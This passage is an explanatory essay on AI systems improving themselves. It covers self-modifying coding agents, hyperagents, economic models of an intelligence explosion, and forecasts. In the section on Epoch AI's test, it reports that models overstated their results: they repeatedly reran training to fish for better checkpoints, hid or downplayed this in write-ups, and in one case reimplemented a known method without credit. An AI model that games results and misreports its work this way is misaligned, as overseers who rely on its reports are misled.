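Two comparison runs tested which parts of the system mattered. In one, the original agent did all the editing, and scores rose early but soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept only its latest working agent, and a single bad edit made later progress harder. The archive protects against this. Along the line of agents leading to the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below the parent's before rising to a new high.

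The full system, in which improved agents do the editing, progressed further than the run with a fixed editor. This is evidence that it improved its ability to improve. But the system never measures how well an agent edits other agents. It uses coding scores as a proxy, on the assumption that better coders are better editors, because editing an agent is itself a coding task. A direct test would have to let each agent edit for many rounds and then score its descendants, which is the kind of lengthy evaluation Szabo had in mind. Even with the proxy, one SWE-bench run takes about two weeks and produces roughly six new agents a day, fewer than the 21 recipes a day that the A-Lab tested with furnaces.

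Other researchers have tried to get closer to the direct test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants) is. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem instead of between rounds.

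The evolved agent also worked with models that weren't used to evolve it. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the original agent scored 23% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 33%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 19% and 59.5%. This newer Claude model was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original tools, but clearly better with the evolved ones. An agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the original score on Polyglot, to 28.9%. An agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5%.

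These gains are substantial, but the starting agent was deliberately simple, and the best closed-source agents of the time still scored higher. Zhang and colleagues say the base model inherently limits what the system can do. They imagine a version that also rewrites its model's training code, but leave that for future work because training a model takes so much computing.

### An editor that can edit itself

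A system that gets better at coding also gets better at changing its own code, but one that gets better at another task, such as writing poetry, does not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the poetry example and describes a system that avoids this problem. Jenny Zhang is a lead author of both papers.

A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can edit anything in the program, including its own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed step written by people turned benchmark records into instructions for the next change. Hyperagents don't have this step, and the meta agent receives the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds remaining. The archive works the same way in both systems.

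On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain about as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers also had them learn two other tasks together. In paper review, the agent reads an AI paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In reward design, it writes the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while the robot learns to move. The agents practised on formulas for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible.

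The researchers ran each method five times, for 100 rounds. These are the median scores on tasks that the agents had not seen:

| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
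| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Part of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review came from fixing the format of the answers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the underlying model may already have been able to judge papers reasonably well. Accuracy figures in the system's notes imply that about half of the papers had been accepted, so random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. The human-designed reviewer's score of 0.630 is a better baseline. The hyperagents' median was higher, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.590 to 0.750, includes 0.630.

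Hyperagents did significantly better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks. Their lead over the version that people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant, so they probably did not find a much better way of improving than people had, but they did not need the hand adaptation. In reward design, the hyperagents' formulas nearly always taught the robot to jump, while those from the hand-adapted system often taught it only to stand tall.

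### Measuring the ability to improve

*Hyperagents* also includes a direct test of the ability to improve. Its measure is called imp@*k*:

imp@*k* = test score of the best task agent generated in *k* attempts − test score of the starting task agent

The meta agent can't change during the test, so the result depends on the editing skill it already has. The researchers took hyperagents that had learned paper review and reward design and gave them 50 attempts at the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Their median imp@50 was 0.630. The original meta agent and those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0.

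The researchers transferred each part of the program separately to find out which was responsible. Transferring only the meta agent gave an imp@50 of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the editing procedure.

The hyperagents had added ordinary engineering practices to that procedure, writing code to track scores from one generation to the next and keeping notes. According to one set of notes, generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers because the previous change had overcorrected. The meta agent consulted notes like these before making further edits.

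This is good evidence that a program can improve its ability to improve, and that the improvement can carry over to an unrelated task. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the task agents again started at zero only because their output was in the wrong format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 attempts. Much of the 0.630 may come from the improved meta agent's ability to fix the format.

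A more demanding test started from ProofAutoGrader, a grading program designed by people. After 200 rounds, a transferred meta agent had raised the program's accuracy on the full set of problems from 56.1% to 60.1%. This gain is much smaller, but it can't be due to formatting.

The advantage of earlier experience also shrank over a longer run. After 200 rounds of editing themselves, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 in mathematics grading and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues note that progress gets harder as scores rise. They still see the result as supporting the possibility of compounding improvement, but write that their experiments "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

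They also list what stayed fixed: the base models, tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* goes too far when it calls such systems "fully open-ended". Lenat learned from Eurisko's credit-stealing heuristic that there are good reasons to keep the scoring fixed.

### Can a model invent a better training method?

The most important fixed part of these agents is the base model, which depends on how its developers train it. AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training faster but did not change what Gemini learns from it. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a test of whether models can invent a better training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the results.

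Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then looked for models that had never seen the SDPO paper, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It asked each model to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the improvement over the existing method with SDPO's.

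Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. By a more generous assessment it achieved 35%, but its method slowed training considerably, and Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention any. Because of the inflated scores, people had to check every result.

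Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch AI could test only whether they could make a known method work. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the original paper. The models therefore also had trouble carrying out the right idea once they had it. Kirgis and colleagues saw a somewhat different weakness in agents that did the engineering well but abandoned promising ideas too early.

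One task is a small sample, and the standard was high, since SDPO worked well enough to publish. Nobody knows how often a human researcher with the same 3,000 hours would match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they also say that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

Models do much better when the goal is to speed up an existing method and people work alongside them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI evaluation group METR, gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Like imp@50, this test keeps the task the same and changes the editor. It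 shows that the newer model is more useful for improving training tools, but not that models produced the newer model without people.

### The parts that stay fixed

The self-improvement claim now has real instances. Machines have sped up the training of the models they run on, rewritten the code that directs them and improved the procedure that does the rewriting. But each system changed only part of what determines its performance:

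| System | What it changed | What it left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The speed of Gemini's training and the design of its chips | Its own search procedure, and what Gemini's training teaches |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools, instructions and way of working | The base model, the step that produces instructions, the choice of parents and the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The same, and the editing procedure | The base model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
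| Models in Epoch AI's test | A training method, with little or no gain | Their own training, the goal and the way of measuring success |

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes automating AI research as the goal of the leading laboratories. To achieve this, a system would have to change both the agent's code and the base model, then use the result to make the next round of changes. None of these systems has done that. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents can edit almost everything except the base model, and AlphaEvolve helps train a base model but doesn't edit itself.

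Szabo's objection is strongest for the base model. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested 80 new agents in two weeks. If each test required a 100-day training run of a leading model, 80 tests in a row would take about 22 years, and running them all at once would take 80 times the computing power of one run. Developers therefore try most ideas on small models first. But a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so someone still has to decide which changes are worth a full training run.

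## From self-improvement to accelerating growth

Whether improvements like AlphaEvolve's 1% saving accelerate depends on how large each one is compared with the last.

Suppose a system's first change makes it 1% better, and each later change yields a fixed fraction *f* of the gain before it. If *f* is below 1, the gains can never add up to more than 1% ÷ (1 − *f*), however long the system runs. Added up without compounding, they look like this:

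| Each gain as a fraction of the last | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 9/10 | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 99/100 | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | No limit |
| 11/10 | 16% | About 138,000% | No limit |

It is hard to predict the outcome from the early rounds. After ten rounds, a system that will eventually double its performance and stop has gained 9.6%, while one that will improve forever has gained 10%. The self-modifying agents of 2025 and 2026 ran for 80 to 200 rounds on benchmarks with a maximum score, so we can't tell from their results which row they belong in.

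### The returns parameter

Economists replace the rounds with a continuous model of research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much work it gets out of a given computer, and *E* is the research effort that goes into improving it. The exponent λ determines how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. If research effort stays fixed and β is positive, growth slows as the software improves.

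Now suppose machines do all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then a constant times *A*^(λ − β), which rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β. In other words, progress accelerates if

*r* = λ ÷ β > 1

The returns parameter *r* is the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort expands the automated workforce by more than the next doubling requires.

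Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of published estimates. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes only about 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. By the same arithmetic, infinitely many doublings would take only 19 months, which is impossible. They acknowledge that the model breaks down at that extreme, and that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

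With a value below 1, software in this model keeps improving without limit, but ever more slowly. If λ = 0.83 and β = 1, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, the eleventh takes nearly 15. The self-improvement claim would then be true even though the speed claim was false.

### Published estimates of *r*

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the efficiency of AI models at a fixed level of performance doubles about 1.33 times a year. Research staff at the leading laboratories doubles about 1.24 times a year, so *r* is about 1.07.

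Other researchers used different data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by counting papers in three fields of AI. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* are both studies from the research group Forethought. Ege Erdil and two co-authors studied computer chess, where, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), data is most readily available.

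| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and co-authors | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
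| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models, laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central values are above 1, but most ranges extend below it. The estimates also overlap, since two rely on computer vision, three use the same method, and the worked example from Chan and colleagues averages those three.

The measurements behind these estimates are poor. A count of papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader measure, including academic research, would probably show slower growth in effort and therefore a higher *r*.

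Measures of software progress differ even more. Tadepalli combined four, with growth rates ranging from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. With the same staff figures, *r* would be about 0.1 using only the lowest rate and about 1.4 using only the highest. The lowest comes from a study that retrained older model designs with and without later innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the size of the training run. If most innovations pay off only in larger runs, a machine improving its software on a fixed stock of computers would progress much more slowly than the historical record suggests.

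### Amdahl's law and scarce computing power

The basic model assumes that machines do all the research. If they do only part of it, Amdahl's law limits the benefit. When machines do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If machines do 90% of the work 100 times as fast, research becomes 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast machines would speed it up only tenfold, because the remaining 10% would take as long as before. Thorstad uses the 90% case to argue that a single bottleneck can prevent an explosion.

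One reply is that the remaining tenth can shrink. Tadepalli models this with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. Two doublings would cut a human share of 10% to 4% and then to 1.6%, raising the limit on the speed-up from 10 times to 25 and then to about 62.

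In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires machines to take over tasks quickly enough and to become efficient enough at those tasks. Takeover looks fast enough, with a return of 3.45 where 1 is required, although the range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1. Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion.

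This reply to Thorstad assumes that the time a task takes people determines whether a machine can do it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had more trouble choosing ideas than doing the engineering. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that the benchmarks used to measure time horizons omit much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects without a clear criterion of success. If choosing what to work on stays difficult for machines, part of research could remain hard to automate even as time horizons lengthen.

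Research also needs computers for experiments, and a larger automated workforce doesn't supply them. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out a case in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30 times. The standard formula, with equal weights on researchers and computing, shows why. If the number of researchers rises *n*-fold and computing stays fixed, the speed-up is

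(½ + ½ × *n*^(−0.2))^(−5)

A thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 10 times as fast, and a million times as many would make it about 24 times as fast. The speed-up has a limit of 2^5, or 32 times, which rules out unlimited acceleration, but a 30-fold speed-up would still fit a year of progress into about 12 days.

Ho and Whitfill also consider a formula that gives computing two thirds of the weight. With computing fixed, doubling the number of researchers then increases research output by only 26%. This divides every estimate of *r* by three, so all the central values fall below 1. The two-thirds figure is a rough guess based on how companies divide their spending.

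Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave conflicting answers. According to Chan and colleagues, much depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, the data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. If small experiments predict what works at full scale, better software lets researchers run more of them on the same machines. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

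### Chalmers, Hanson and Yudkowsky

Before anyone tried to estimate *r*, philosophers argued about the same quantity in other terms. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, means that *f* in the series is at least 1. He argued that a 10% increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%. He wrote that even among people, a modest difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, is the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing important.

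Thorstad makes two good objections. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his example is weak evidence about whether returns diminish later. Using him as an example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

A defender of Chalmers can drop the word "intelligence" and measure the ability to improve AI directly. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small language model. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 16.5 times in November and 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The models clearly became much better at this task, but the thesis concerns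 how much better a system can make its successor. These results can't test the thesis because producing each new model also took a lot of human work and growing amounts of computing.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether one self-improving machine could pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky later described Hanson's view, without Hanson's confirmation, as roughly that any one AI would be small beside a world economy of billions of people, so most progress would keep coming from elsewhere and growth would rise gradually. Hanson still predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

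Yudkowsky replied that agriculture, science and computers never let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could use its gains to make those kinds of improvements to itself. He also pointed out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. He called this comparison an incredible oversimplification, and it is weak evidence about engineering, because the time evolution took doesn't measure how much research a similar gain would need.

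So far, Hanson's picture fits the industry better than Yudkowsky's. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available models trail the best private ones by only about four months. But Yudkowsky's feedback loop is becoming more important inside companies. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

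Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's nuclear pile also shows why delays matter. About 0.6% of the neutrons from fission emerge late, and Fermi's reaction depended on them. If prompt neutrons alone had sustained the same rate of multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Companies can use better software almost at once, while better chips take years to reach a data centre. A large training run takes three months or more, so ten generations that each needed one would take at least two and a half years, however good the returns. Developers might shorten this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but nobody knows how much a model can improve this way.

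### Thorstad's and Szabo's growth objections

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. For example, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that employing machines as researchers would not help, because discoveries become harder to make no matter who does the research.

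He is right about the pond, but the growth model already includes this effect as β. Growth can still accelerate if the number of fishers rises fast enough to make up for it, and his main example suggests that it could. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold while chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years. That is about 21.5 doublings of output for 4.2 doublings of effort, which gives an *r* of about 5. The effort includes equipment as well as people, so the figure for researchers alone would be lower. Even so, *r* can be well above 1 while research productivity falls steeply. Faster chips did not cause an explosion because they did only a little of the chip designers' work.

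Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts. Chess ratings are a poor example because the scale is logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying the expected odds of winning by about ten. He also invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a reasonable candidate. By Clark's figures, it rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. However, by an estimate Tadepalli uses, more than half of the horizon's growth came from increased computing, which a software-only loop would not have.

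His demand for evidence that growth will *continue* is harder to meet. A famous model from 1960 fitted the history of world population well and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Birth rates fell, and demographers now expect a peak of around 11 billion. The estimates of *r* are similar projections, because they come from decades when research effort grew far more slowly than it would with a million automated researchers. Supporters of the speed claim can reply that growth only has to last long enough to leave people far behind. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. That would be more than enough, but the range is very wide and remains an assumption.

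Nick Szabo wrote in 2011 that evolutionary algorithms follow a logarithmic learning curve, so each further gain takes exponentially more work, and that they succeed only where easy discoveries remain. Koza's results fit this curve, since each step in his progression took roughly ten times as much computing as the last. Yudkowsky's argument for a "fizzle" uses the same curve. If an amount of work *w* improves an AI by log *w*, reinvesting the gain brings the total improvement to log(*w* + log *w*). With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, that raises the improvement from 6.908 to 6.915.

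Szabo was describing a single search on a single problem. If all AI research followed the same curve, *r* would fall towards zero and the speed claim would be false. But from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Research effort was also growing exponentially, and on a logarithmic curve that growth would have produced far smaller gains. A field can improve faster than its individual searches because researchers keep changing the methods and the problems. A machine would have to do the same to improve faster than Szabo's curve, which takes more than searching well.

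### Shallow and deep improvements in the nanoGPT speedrun

Discovery systems could help to estimate *r*, because researchers can record the resources each run uses and the improvement it produces. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, is a useful source of such data. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4, or five halvings. METR values contests like this because they measure the contributions of people and AI agents on the same scale.

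In July 2026, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Estimating *r* also requires the total spent so far. If contributors had already put in labour worth $250,000, another $2,500 would be 1% more effort for 1% more speed, a return of 1. If they had put in $500,000, it would be only 0.5% more effort for the same gain, a return of 2. AlphaEvolve's published results also give the savings without the cumulative effort behind them.

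A return also contributes little to growth if a system can collect it only once. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the high branches. Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 60. Each day it picks half of the reachable apples that remain, while a person working on an identical tree picks a tenth of all the apples left. After five days, the robot's tree has 42 apples left and the person's has 59. The person overtakes the robot on the ninth day. The robot can never get below 40 apples, and adding a second robot would only clear the low branches sooner.

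In this model, each new generation of agents produces a jump in progress and then runs out of improvements it can find. When people take over again, they progress at the same proportional rate as before, but from a better starting point. Cunningham and Shetty estimated very roughly that the agents of March 2026 could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-optimized program. Because an agent runs out of improvements, running it twice would not double this gain.

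The speedrun's records show the difference in depth:

| Change | Kind of improvement | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, a new training algorithm | Original research | 21% |
| "Skip connections" across the network | Idea from computer vision | 8% |
| Two known changes to the network's design | Imported technique | 32% |
| FlexAttention | Imported software | 30% |
| Faster library calls in place of Python loops | Contributed by an AI system | About 1.2% |
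| Two chip operations combined into one | Contributed by an AI system | About 0.9% |

Cunningham and Shetty count the first two as deep improvements and the last two as shallow. Muon was later used to train language models with up to a trillion parameters, so it was useful far beyond the contest. But the largest gains in the table came from importing things that already existed, which takes wide knowledge more than originality. Agents with that knowledge might therefore find large improvements without deep ideas.

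The company Prime Intellect tested agents on a version of the speedrun in about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining methods, but struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. In another experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small model's training over two days. The agent kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach a standard level of performance by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but did not consider them groundbreaking research.

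The model makes two simplifications that favour sceptics. Its robots have a fixed reach, and picking one apple never exposes another. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that, in reality, human discoveries create new opportunities for agents. They also consider a version in which agents improve their successors. Growth then becomes explosive if each doubling of an agent's time horizon produces more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements each increase in reach exposes, which nobody has measured.

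The agents can also solve harder problems than they could that spring. Cunningham and Shetty quoted Terence Tao's description of AI as good at solving the easiest of many open problems. By November, OpenAI's models had solved a hard one by finding the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. But the models in Epoch AI's October test fell far short of a training method that people had invented.

### Forecasts in late 2026

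Forecasters have mostly based their predictions on what the models can do, because there is little evidence about returns. In May 2026, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. His evidence was the rise in METR's time horizon and rapid gains in tests of coding, reproducing papers and speeding up training. He doubted that AI could yet produce radically new ideas, but argued that AI progress may not need them because most of it comes from methodical engineering.

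Company leaders have given similar dates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that one was a few years away. Both know more than outsiders about their companies' systems, but they benefit when investors expect rapid progress. According to Epoch AI, forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or benchmark scores, and have little direct evidence about research itself.

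Advances in mathematics changed at least one prominent forecast. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The mathematical results are good evidence that machines can find ideas that experts missed, which many sceptics had doubted. They are weaker evidence about *r*, because checking a proof does not require a training run. Someone who thinks that experiments and computing power limit AI research would therefore also have expected mathematics to advance first.

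Ege Erdil, who co-authored the chess estimate, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Clark and Erdil disagree about timing, but they are also forecasting different things. Machines could take over AI research by the end of 2028 even if *r* is below 1. In that case, progress would jump when millions of automated researchers started work, then slow as they used up the ideas they could find.
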